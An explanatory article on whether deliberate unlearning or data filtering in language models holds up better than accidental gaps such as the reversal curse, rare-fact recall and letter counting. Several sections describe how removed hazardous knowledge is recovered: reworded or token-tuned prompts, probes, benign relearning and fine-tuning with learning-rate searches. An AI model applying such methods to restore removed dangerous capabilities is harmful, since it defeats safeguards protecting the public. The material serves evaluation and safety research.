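# Whether engineered capability removal is sturdier than accidental gaps in language models

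## What a capability gap is and how its sturdiness is tested

A capability gap is a task that a language model fails even though its general ability suggests it should succeed. Some gaps are accidents of how the model learned or how it reads text. For example, a model may answer a question about a fact but fail when the same fact is asked about in reverse, or write a competent essay but miscount the letters in one of its words. Other gaps are deliberate. A developer may try to leave a model without knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. In both cases, an outsider sees only a wrong answer or no answer, and can't tell whether the knowledge is missing or just hard to bring out. Researchers try to recover the knowledge to find out which is true.

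### Tokens, weights and training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is often a single token, while a rare one is often several. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. The network turns the tokens of a text into layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, and uses the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. The weights stay the same from one question to the next, but the activations are computed anew for each text. A fact can therefore be stored in the weights without appearing in the activations that a particular question produces.

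Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a vast body of text, and a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and changes the weights in much the same way, but on far less text, which the developer chooses to suit the model to a task or to make it refuse certain requests.

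Some developers keep a model's weights private and let customers send it questions. Others publish the weights. Anyone who downloads such an open-weight model can fine-tune it on any text, unmonitored, on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Training on a few harmful examples is often enough to remove a model's refusals. Several groups have therefore proposed a capability gap as a firmer limit on misuse, because a model without the dangerous knowledge can't provide it even when it no longer refuses. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that no later user can reactivate a capability the model never learned. This argument works only if the gap is real. A developer who publishes a model because of a gap that turns out to close after an afternoon of fine-tuning can't undo the mistake.

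### Intended or not, absent or out of reach

Whether anybody intended a gap is a separate question from whether the capability is absent or only inaccessible. It is absent if the weights do not hold the information, and inaccessible if they hold it but ordinary questions fail to bring it out. Information about events after a model's training text is plainly absent, although nobody designed that gap. A developer, on the other hand, may work hard to delete a subject and finish with weights that still contain it.

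Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a strict definition of absence, under which a fact is absent from the weights if, roughly, they would look the same had the fact been different. This definition is easier to apply to single facts than to skills. The weights may or may not hold the founding year of the World Health Organization, but it is much less clear what it would mean for them to hold part of the ability to program, and Deeb and Roger concede that their test does not cover such skills.

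In *Open-MMUnlearning*, a framework for testing removal in models that take both images and text, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) point out that a lower score on the removed subject may reflect suppressed output or a general loss of ability. Careful studies therefore also report scores on unrelated tasks, which would drop too if the model had lost ability in general.

Developers can deliberately create a capability gap at different stages. Unlearning changes a trained model to remove its knowledge of a chosen subject. Pretraining data filtering removes text on that subject from the corpus before training. Intervention during pretraining controls how such text changes the weights, for instance by directing knowledge of the subject into a separate module that the developer can withhold at release.

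### Recovery tests, from weakest to strongest

The easiest recovery test is to ask the question again in different words, in another format, or with room for the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025), a survey, treats a direct question as the minimum evidence of suppression and uses reworded questions to check whether the developer has blocked the subject or just one way of asking about it. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports that simple changes to the prompt can defeat some unlearning methods. If rewording recovers the answer, that is strong evidence that the knowledge was only inaccessible, because the new prompt added no information, though the tester still has to rule out lucky guesses and inferences from related facts. If rewording fails, the result shows little, because nobody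 can try every prompt. Deeb and Roger mention an unlearning method that withstood many automated attacks but failed against prompts written by hand.

The tester can also put information into the prompt. If the prompt contains the missing fact, for example in a page pasted from a textbook, a good answer shows that the model can use the knowledge, but not whether the weights ever held it. That result is still useful because, as Tse and colleagues note, filtering does not stop a model from working with dangerous material that somebody supplies. A poor answer suggests that the model lacks more than the facts. To learn about the weights, testers supply related material instead. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) places five worked question-and-answer pairs on the same concept before each test question, leaves out the answer to that question, and takes a higher score as a sign that the knowledge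 can still be recovered.

However, a prompt can itself supply information about the answers. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined prompts that an algorithm had tuned, token by token, to elicit biology knowledge after unlearning. Each prompt had 100 tokens from a vocabulary of nearly 32,000, so it could hold about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. Specifying the right answer for 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits, so the prompt could in principle have held the answers. They also tuned a prompt on a model that had memorised the test, then gave it to the ordinary version of the same model. That model's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, although nothing had been removed from it. The scoring rule also mattered. With a tuned prompt, accuracy was 53.9% when the model's most likely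 answer letter counted and 26.3% when it had to write the answer out.

In probing, the tester trains a small classifier, the probe, to read the missing information from the model's activations rather than its answers. If the probe succeeds, the information reaches the activations even though it doesn't appear in the output. This conclusion holds only if the same kind of probe fails on a model that never saw the material, since otherwise the probe may have picked up the answer from the question or from its own training examples. Here too, failure is weak evidence that the information is gone. Deeb and Roger observe that linear probes, the simplest kind, are not powerful enough to detect information that stays in the weights. These probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs the activations, but suitable prompts still get the knowledge out of those models.

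The remaining tests change the model's weights. A tester may retrain the model on text that does not contain the removed knowledge, a method called benign relearning. If the knowledge returns, that suggests the model had retained it, because the text could have taught little or none of it. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) describes models that produced certain keywords again after retraining on passages that omitted them. In one case, the text named characters close to Hermione in the Harry Potter books but never Hermione herself. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that retraining on one hazardous subject, biology, also brought back removed knowledge of another, cybersecurity, which is hard to explain unless a common mechanism had been blocking both.

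A model that does not produce removed knowledge after benign relearning may still hold all of it. *Beyond Forgetting* reports that irrelevant text restored none of the knowledge, while a small number of relevant samples restored it in full. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) removed a single secret from a controlled test model. During fifty steps of training on background text, the edited model never gave the secret a probability above 0.0026. Training on the secret itself raised that probability above 0.90 after one step, and a probe could read the secret perfectly throughout. The tests can therefore be ranked by the effort and access they require, but a gap can survive a more demanding test after failing a less demanding one.

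The hardest test is retraining the model on the removed subject, though a gap may survive it because the tester attacked badly. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared five settings of the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, and three of them did not amount to an attack. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change, also mattered: too small a value recovered nothing and too large a one destroyed the model. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested could prevent relearning after a sufficient search over learning rates. A model can also appear resistant because it is damaged. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), some models regained little because their general behaviour had already collapsed. Finally, a gap may survive because nobody has yet tried the right attack. *Unlearning's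 Blind Spots* (2025), on image classifiers, reports that existing relearning attacks were mostly ineffective, warns that this "does not imply safety", and introduces a new attack that exploits structure the older ones had not.

Success at this level is harder to interpret than failure, because training on a subject teaches the subject. *Distance Is Not Enough* finds that, with enough passes over the data, the knowledge eventually returns under every method, so the remaining question is how fast. Researchers measure this speed by the number of training tokens or steps needed for recovery, a figure that means little without a comparison. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a review of 187 papers, that forgetting should be judged by how readily a model relearns with minimal guidance. Their own experiment compares unlearned models with one retrained without the data.

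### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer tests a model on four-option questions about a hazardous subject, where blind guessing would score 25%. The model scores 60% at first and 26% after the developer applies an unlearning method. An outside tester then fine-tunes the model on texts about the subject, and the score rises to 55%. These figures are invented.

Since 25% comes free, the quantity of interest is the margin above it. The model began with a margin of 35 points and after retraining has one of 30:

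(55 − 25) / (60 − 25) = 30 / 35 ≈ 86%

Taken alone, 86% looks like proof that the unlearning hid the knowledge and that retraining uncovered it. But the tester has just trained the model on the subject, and a model that had never met the subject would have learned something too. To find out how much, the tester needs a never-exposed control: a model of the same design that went through pretraining on the same corpus without the texts in question. Give it the same retraining, and suppose it reaches 35%:

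(35 − 25) / (60 − 25) = 10 / 35 ≈ 29%

New learning can thus account for about 29% of the original margin. The treated model regained another 20 points, about 57% of the margin, beyond what the control gained, which is evidence that its weights still held some of the capability. This estimate assumes that the two models learn equally well from the same texts. Unlearning may have made the treated model a worse learner, in which case the retained share is larger than 57%.

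If the control had also reached 55%, the 86% would not have been evidence of hidden knowledge, because the retraining would have been enough to teach the subject from nothing. The tester would then have to repeat the test with less retraining. If both models had stopped at 35%, the result would be consistent with the knowledge being absent, provided that the treated model still did well on other subjects and the tester had searched properly for better training settings.

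Retraining can improve a model's answers by teaching it something new rather than by recovering removed knowledge, as Feng and colleagues showed with a benchmark of questions about 200 fictitious authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before the benchmark existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on held-out ones. Training on some questions should not have helped with the rest, since they concern different invented people. But accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, apparently because the questions share patterns. In an unlearning study without a control, that rise would have looked like recovered knowledge.

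A strict control requires a second pretraining run, which is expensive. A cheaper option is to fine-tune a model on invented facts, remove them, and use a copy from before the fine-tuning as the control. Deeb and Roger caution that this can make removal look sturdier than it is. In their experiments, some removal methods looked much sturdier on facts from fine-tuning than on facts from pretraining, and hazardous knowledge in a real model comes mostly from pretraining.

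## Rare facts and reversed questions

Two of the accidental gaps concern facts. Models often fail on reversed questions, and they do worse on obscure facts than on famous ones. Researchers at first tended to think both failures occurred because training had not stored the facts, but more recent tests suggest that the largest models store most of them in their weights.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on a statement in the order "A is B" often cannot use it in the order "B is A". To ensure that the facts were new to the model, they had GPT-4 invent celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on 30 facts that always put the name first and 30 that always put the description first, each in 30 wordings. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, so that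 the model could learn the general pattern that such statements can be reversed.

When questions followed the training order, the largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave the right name for 96.7% of description-first facts and the right description for 50.0% of name-first facts. The second score is lower partly because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. When questions reversed the training order, the model scored 0.1% on description-first facts and 0.0% on name-first facts.

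A model that scores zero may still have a partial memory, since the right name may have become more probable without becoming the most probable. The researchers therefore compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same training set, and found no significant difference in any of 12 fine-tuned models across four sizes. A larger training set, other training settings and a different model family, Llama-1, did not help. Yet models easily reversed the statement "A is B" when it was in the prompt, so they could handle the logic but not apply it to a fact learned in training.

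The likely cause is next-token training. When the training text reads "Daphne Barrington is the director of…", the program adjusts the weights to make the description more probable after the name. Nothing in that step makes the name more probable after the description, because the name has already gone by. Berglund and colleagues offer this only as a sketch. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove a version of it for a simplified network with one layer. The weights of that network form a grid with a column for each entity in the question and a row for each possible answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the number in Alice's column and Bob's row. The question "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on the number in Bob's column and Alice's row, which this training does not raise above the numbers for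 the other wives. So the network scores every candidate equally:

score(Alice | Bob's wife) − score(any other wife | Bob's wife) = 0

The training data of real models covers most celebrities in both orders, though often not equally. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 to name their parents. It succeeded 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded for 33% of those pairs. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Tom Cruise when asked for her son. The drop is steeper than a fall from 79% to 33%, because the second question covered only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right.

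Berglund and colleagues call this second result tentative because they could not see how often GPT-4's training text mentioned each pair in each order. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, which could explain some of its failures. But the Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

By Deeb and Roger's strict definition, GPT-4 contains information about Tom Cruise's parentage, because its weights would presumably be different if his mother had been someone else. The reversed question just fails to elicit it.

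### Facts that seldom appear in the training text

Far fewer pages mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer than mention her son, Tom Cruise. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how such rarity affects accuracy. For each question in a quiz dataset, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of the questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about ten thousand. These counts are rough, since only about 60% of the 300 documents checked by hand contained anything relevant to the question.

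Kandpal and colleagues used human answers to check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. People who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, first on a full corpus and then without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which made up about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the full corpus. Developers now filter training data in the same way to keep hazardous subjects out of a model.

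Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rises with the logarithm of model size. They extrapolated from this trend to estimate that a model would need about a quadrillion weights to do well on these facts. They also expected more text to help little, because the large corpora cover much the same facts. The document counts from any two of the five corpora they studied had rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

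Many readers took these results to mean that models lack the capacity to store rare facts. Accuracy alone can't establish that.

### Stored but not recalled

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of error. They built a benchmark called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia articles, with ten questions on each fact, and used it to test 13 models from the GPT, Gemini and Gemma families. One fact might be that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club. A direct question follows the article's order and asks where Oasis played its first concert, while a reversed question asks which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk.

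Two of the ten questions test whether the model has stored the fact. In one, the model receives the article up to the point where the answer would appear, a median of about 100 words, and has to continue the text. In the other, a direct question replaces the last sentence of that passage. Four more questions, two direct and two reversed, come without the article and test whether the model can recall the fact. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these recall questions.

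The researchers collected eight answers to each question and computed a grade from those that a second model could mark as right or wrong:

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes *at least one* of the two storage questions, and as known if it passes *all four* recall questions. The researchers tested recall both with and without reasoning. They tested storage only without reasoning, because a model that works through intermediate steps before answering might derive the answer from other facts.

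By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded between 95% and 98% of the facts. However, the strongest models failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning, and 11–12% with it.

The failures were concentrated on rare facts and reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues used visits to a Wikipedia page as a proxy for popularity and compared the most visited fifth of pages with the least visited fifth. The recall figures in the table cover only facts the model had encoded.

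| Model and type of fact or question | Encoded | Recalled without reasoning | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, popular facts | 99.5% | 84.6% | 11.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro, rare facts | 94.5% | 63.3% | 20.1 points |
| GPT-5, direct questions | not split by direction | 82.9% | 12 points |
| GPT-5, reversed questions | not split by direction | 74% | 19 points |

Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly as many of the rare facts as of the popular ones, but recalled far fewer of them. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference for any model, so awkward phrasing does not explain the failures.

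Models built for reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly helps a model find what it has already stored. Deduction could also account for part of the difference, because a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts from which to infer it. Calderon and colleagues consider this explanation less likely because each question asks for a single fact and needs no chain of inference. They also rule out a wider spread of guesses as the main cause, because the models' answers to a given question became more consistently correct.

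The multiple-choice results are the most striking, but they prove less than Calderon and colleagues conclude. When the right answer was one of four options, no model did appreciably worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, and nine of the 13 did better. They infer that the models store the association in both directions and fail only at recall. But the options include the missing name, so a model that sees "Oasis" can confirm the choice using the forward fact, that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk. The results therefore show that the models store the fact, but storing it in one direction would be enough to produce these scores. Reasoning may help with reversed questions in the same way, if the model lists candidate bands and then checks each one.

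Even on that more cautious reading, the strongest models had stored at least 95% of the facts but failed to recall at least 25% of them. When a frontier model can't recall a fact of this sort, the fact is usually stored but inaccessible.

### How far the finding reaches

Calderon and colleagues define encoding by what a model writes, because they had no access to the weights of GPT-5 or Gemini. This means a correct guess from the article's text would count as a stored fact. They tried to choose answers that the passage does not give away, and their results for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models, suggest that they mostly succeeded. The smallest Gemma 3, with a billion weights, was given the same passages and still failed to encode 85% of the facts. But larger models are also better at guessing, and a clean control would require an equally strong model that had never read these articles,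 which was not available.

Part of the gap also comes from the definitions. A fact needs one pass out of two to count as encoded and four out of four to count as known, so an inconsistent model will seem to store more than it can recall. The table gives a rough idea of how much this matters, since GPT-5 failed to recall about 17% of the facts it had encoded even when the questions ran in the easier, direct order. A more lenient definition of knowing would narrow the gap but not close it.

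Wikipedia is also a favourable source, because developers tend to give it priority in their training corpora and even the least popular fifth of the facts come from subjects notable enough to have an article. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of work on rare knowledge, describes failures on specialised, cultural and time-bound facts that persist as models grow. WikiProfile can't show whether a frontier model has stored a laboratory technique that only a few papers describe. Developers mostly try to remove specialist knowledge, and models may not have stored 95% of that.

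Smaller models do lack much of the knowledge. Even the largest Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, failed to encode 23% of the facts. As the models in this family grew, they failed to encode fewer facts but more often failed to recall the ones they had encoded. These recall failures peaked at 40% of all facts without reasoning and 33% with it. Many facts that were absent from the smaller models were therefore present but inaccessible in the larger ones. The models that Kandpal and colleagues tested in 2022 may have had both problems, but we can't work out the proportion from their accuracy figures.

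### Training that closes the reversal gap

Several groups have changed how a model learns so that a fact seen in one order also becomes usable in the other. The most direct method is to train on the text backwards as well. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, used every passage twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. The name then comes before the description in one version and after it in the other, so ordinary next-token training covers both directions. Models trained this way did far better on reversed questions than standard models trained with the same amount of computation. The method doubles the number of training tokens, so using the whole corpus requires twice as much training.

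Another option is to change what the model has to predict. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. They designed a fine-tuning method to give Llama a similar two-way objective, and it raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

Ma and colleagues kept next-token training but added sentences that seem to carry no information, which they call an identity bridge. Alongside "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", the model also trains on "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". The training data still contains no reversed facts, such as "The name of Bob's wife is Alice". But "Alice's husband" and "Bob" now lead to the same name, so the model can apply what it has learned about the wife of Alice's husband to the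 wife of Bob. With 100 invented couples, the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on reversed questions rose from nearly 0% to about 50%.

This result is fragile. The simpler sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work at all, although it is equivalent in the researchers' theory. Accuracy also depended on how the names split into tokens. It was nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers and only 10% when they were three tokens long. Average accuracy ranged from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small during training. Many of the remaining errors came from a shortcut in which the model copied the name in the question, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob.

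Masked diffusion models escape much of the reversal curse without any special data. They generate text by filling in blanked-out tokens in any order, and each blank can draw on words to its left and right. Training on "A is B" therefore sometimes blanks out A and asks the model to recover it from B. At first sight this explains everything, but Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, noticed a missing step. The training example puts the blank before B, while the reversed question puts it after B, so the model still has to carry what it learned from one position to the other. In a one-layer model, they show that the word B at position *j* adds the following amount to the score of A at a blank in position *i*:

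α(i, j) × Y(A, B)

The first factor, α(i, j), is the model's attention from the blank to B, which depends on position. The second, Y(A, B), measures how strongly B points to A, regardless of where the two words appear. Training on the forward sentence raises Y(A, B), which the model also uses to answer the reversed question. The trained one-layer models answered between 34% and 56% of reversed questions, depending on text length, compared with 0% for a similar next-token model.

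The researchers also varied how the model represents position, which the theory predicts should matter. In sequences of ten tokens, accuracy on reversed questions was 99.8% with a method in which position affects attention only by adding a fixed amount that depends on distance. Accuracy was 11.5% with a method that mixes position into each word's representation, which prevents the model from storing a single Y(A, B). When the researchers fine-tuned LLaDA, a full-sized masked diffusion model, on forward facts alone, the probability of the correct reversed answer rose but stayed below that of the forward answer.

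In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (April 2026), Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry gave reasons to doubt that a model trained with blanks stores a fact once and can read it from either end, even if it scores well in both directions. They trained models with blanks on several sets of invented facts, including Berglund and colleagues' celebrities. Reversed accuracy on the celebrities was 86.4% with one masking method and 45.0% with another. They repeated the training without ever blanking out the first entity in a fact, so the models never had to predict it from the rest. Reversed accuracy fell to 0% on every set where they could run this test.

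Inside the models, the activations for a fact and for its reverse were far apart. The researchers trained a linear probe to pick out the step from a fact to its reverse among steps from that fact to other facts. In a version of Gemma 3, the probe could not distinguish the reversal from a step to an unrelated fact. In BERT, an older model that learned mainly by filling in blanks, the probe confused reversals mainly with steps to other facts about the same subject. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, but they accept that a more complicated link, which a linear probe would miss, could still connect them.

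This fits the theory from Jeon and colleagues, although they write of "shared" storage. The forward sentence and the reversed question both use their number Y(A, B) only when A is the missing word in both. Predicting B from A uses a different number, Y(B, A). Training with blanks raises both numbers because it sometimes hides A and sometimes B. If full-sized models work the same way, an unlearning method that erases a fact in one direction may leave it intact in the other, and testing with only forward questions would not reveal what remains.

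All these methods act while a model is learning a fact, so they help little with facts that existing models have already learned in one direction. Reasoning helps with those facts but requires extra computation on every question. On WikiProfile, the frontier models could access 10–20% of the facts only through reasoning.

### Teaching a model facts it lacks

Reasoning rarely helps when a fact is absent. One remedy is to give the model a document that contains the answer, without changing its weights. Kandpal and colleagues found this much more promising than making models larger, although the search systems that fetch the documents also did somewhat worse on rare facts. The other remedy is to train the model on the fact, which is slow and has side effects.

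In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned models on question-answer pairs and varied the share that contained facts new to the model. The models learned the new facts significantly more slowly than examples that agreed with what they already knew. Their tendency to state falsehoods (hallucinate) grew in proportion to the number of new facts they learned. Gekhman and colleagues take this as support for the view that models acquire most of their facts in pretraining, while fine-tuning teaches them to use those facts better.

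Later work offers a partial explanation for the side effect. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites experiments in which a model that had learned new facts assigned the answers a higher probability even in unrelated contexts, as if it were applying the new knowledge too widely. Calderon and colleagues suggest that new facts taught after pretraining may also interfere with older ones, which would help explain why models fail to express knowledge they have stored.

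The difference in learning speed also offers a way to test an engineered removal. If a treated model relearns the removed facts as quickly as it learns examples that match its existing knowledge, its weights probably still hold the facts. If the facts are absent, retraining should be slower and may cause the model to make more mistakes about everything else.

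## Spelling, letter counting and rarely trained tokens

Two more accidental gaps come from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model receives it. One leads models to miscount the letters in a word, even though their weights hold much of the spelling that the task requires. The other makes them respond erratically to a few odd strings that the tokenizer treats as single tokens and that training has taught them almost nothing about.

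### From a word to numbered pieces

Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding, which the explainer *Tokenization* describes. The method starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. It then repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches its target size. The merges depend only on frequency, so GPT-4's tokenizer splits "unbelievable" into "un", "belie" and "vable".

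The same tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" and replaces them with the numbers 496, 675 and 15717, as the blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) shows. The model receives only the numbers. To count the r's, it must have learned that token 496 contains one, token 675 none and token 15717 two, and then add them up:

1 + 0 + 2 = 3

To locate the r's, the model also needs information about the length of each piece and the order of its letters. The letter r comes third in "str", and third and fourth in "berry". Since "str" and "aw" have five letters in total, the r's in the whole word are at positions 3, 5 + 3 = 8 and 5 + 4 = 9.

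### Spelling in the token representations

The network first looks up each token's number in a table to get a list of numbers called the token's embedding. The table is part of the weights, so a token has the same embedding in every text. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, tested whether embeddings contain information about spelling. For each letter of the alphabet, they trained a probe to decide from a token's embedding whether the token contains that letter, using equal numbers of tokens with and without it. They kept all forms of a word in either the training set or the test set, so that a probe could not be trained on "stock" and tested on "stocks". On GPT-J, an open model from 2021, the probes reached an average F1 score of 93.7 out of 100 (F1 penalises both missed letters and false alarms). On random embeddings they scored 48.4, which is about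 chance.

Grammar explains a little of how models know which letters a word contains. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that recognises adverbs can guess the letter. Probes given only grammatical features scored between 52 and 61. Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that models also learn spelling because the tokenizer splits the same word in different ways. GPT's tokenizer keeps "dictionary" whole after a space, splits it into "d" and "ictionary" without one, and splits the misspelling "dicionary" into "d", "icion" and "ary". Knowing how the pieces are spelled helps a model treat these as the same word. In a small experiment with simple word embeddings, splitting 5% of the words at random raised the probe's score from 63.2 to 66.0.

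Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, ran a stricter test on 16 newer open models with up to 14 billion weights. They placed each word in a sentence that contained no question about it, and counted only probe accuracy above what simple features such as word length could achieve. In all 16 models, the word's tokens encoded its first, last and most frequent letters. About 70% of this signal was already in the embedding, and later layers added the rest. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) likewise concludes that the embedding alone does not contain the full spelling.

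By contrast, the probe could not recover a word's length from the word's own tokens, but could recover it at the end of a prompt that asked for it, so the models apparently compute the length when asked. They probably compute letter counts when asked too, since a count depends on which letter the question names. This gap is therefore harder to classify than a forgotten fact, because a model may have stored a word's letters and still fail to count them.

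### Knowing the letters without using them

Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024) found exactly this combination using *CUTE*, a benchmark of letter and word tasks. They tested models with 7 to 132 billion weights and put four worked examples in each prompt. The models were very good at spelling out common words, but much worse at saying whether a word contained a given letter, and worse still at editing its letters, such as adding "b" after every "e" in "there" to get "thebreb". Edman and colleagues also set the same tasks with whole words in place of letters. Command R+, which has 104 billion weights, could insert words into a sentence as instructed, but its accuracy was 72.8 points lower when it had to insert letters into a word.

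Counting letters turned out to be easier for language models than editing or locating them. In *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025), GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly in 89.5% of test strings, and seven models, mostly from 2024, averaged 77.3%. The average was 32.4% when the models had to give the position of a letter's last occurrence.

Uzan and Pinter's results also suggest that tokenization, the usual explanation for counting errors, is not the only cause. The number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with counting errors, while the length of the word and the number of letters to count mattered more. Tokenization had a clearer effect on questions about a letter's position, where accuracy fell as the token containing the letter grew longer.

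*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that smaller versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 counted letters with close to the 33% accuracy expected from random guessing. It proposes that early layers encode the count and late layers suppress it, which would mean the answer is present but inaccessible. This explanation is tentative because, as Acharya and colleagues point out, the study ran no control tasks to check its probes.

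### Spelling out, reasoning and code

The simplest remedy is to type the word with spaces between its letters, so that each letter becomes a separate token. A model can also spell the word out itself, since it spells well, and then count the letters. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) gives an example in which a reasoning model spells out "strawberry" and finds r's at positions 3, 8 and 9. The model then reverses itself several times, writing "I always thought strawberry has two Rs", before settling on three.

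A code tool avoids the problem because a program reads characters. The model only has to copy the word into a line of code, which it can do without knowing how the word is spelled. However, according to *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?*, somebody has to tell the model to use the tool, and so must already know that it would fail without it.

Reasoning helps less evenly. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. One task was to count the characters in a string. Without reasoning, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% when the word was a single token to 46.2% when it was six or more. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. These figures don't isolate the effect of either tokens or reasoning, because words with more tokens are also longer and some of the models ran in only one of the two modes.

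The random strings in *SyntaxBench* offer a fairer test of the tokenizer. They were as long as the English words, but the tokenizers split them into shorter pieces, averaging 1.9 characters rather than 3.2. Across all the tasks, Larni and colleagues found 25 significant differences between the two kinds of input, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them. If unfamiliarity were the problem, the models should have done worse on the random strings.

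Reasoning also lowered some scores, reducing Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6%. No model could reliably extract a passage from a document of several hundred words when given only the passage's start and end positions, and the best score was 6.75%.

By late 2025, the leading commercial models had learned to answer how many r's are in "strawberry", but apparently had not learned to count letters in general. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini answered the strawberry question correctly but still made mistakes on made-up or misspelled words. It also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question. *blueberry hill* (2025) describes GPT-5 repeatedly giving the wrong number of b's in "blueberry", and TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the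 simple strawberry test* describes users who got the improved chatbot to miscount letters in "cranberry". People went looking for these failures, on models that developers have since replaced, so the examples don't show how often current models miscount.

### Reading bytes

A model that reads bytes receives each letter of an English word separately. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte models and token models of similar design from scratch, then fine-tuned both on tasks like those in the *CUTE* benchmark. At 3 billion weights, the byte model scored 99.9% on the benchmark and the token model 80.8%. The smallest byte model, at 200 million weights, scored 99.2%. Byte models need more computation, because their sequences were about 4.5 times as long. When both kinds of model had the same amount of computation for training, the token models predicted text better.

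Practice on letter tasks matters at least as much as access to the letters. *Bolmo* (2025) converted Olmo 3, an open model that reads tokens, into a byte model, and its score on *CUTE* rose from 56.9 to 78.6. But a copy of Olmo 3 that received the same additional training and still read tokens reached 72.9, which is about three quarters of the gain:

(72.9 − 56.9) / (78.6 − 56.9) = 16.0 / 21.7 ≈ 74%

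Letter tasks made up only about 0.04% of that training text, and none used the test words. Without such tasks, the byte models did not pick up this knowledge during their short training. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) also found that access to letters is not enough for a model to edit them. Its byte model spelled words correctly 97.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a token model. But it followed instructions to insert letters only 7.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for the token model.

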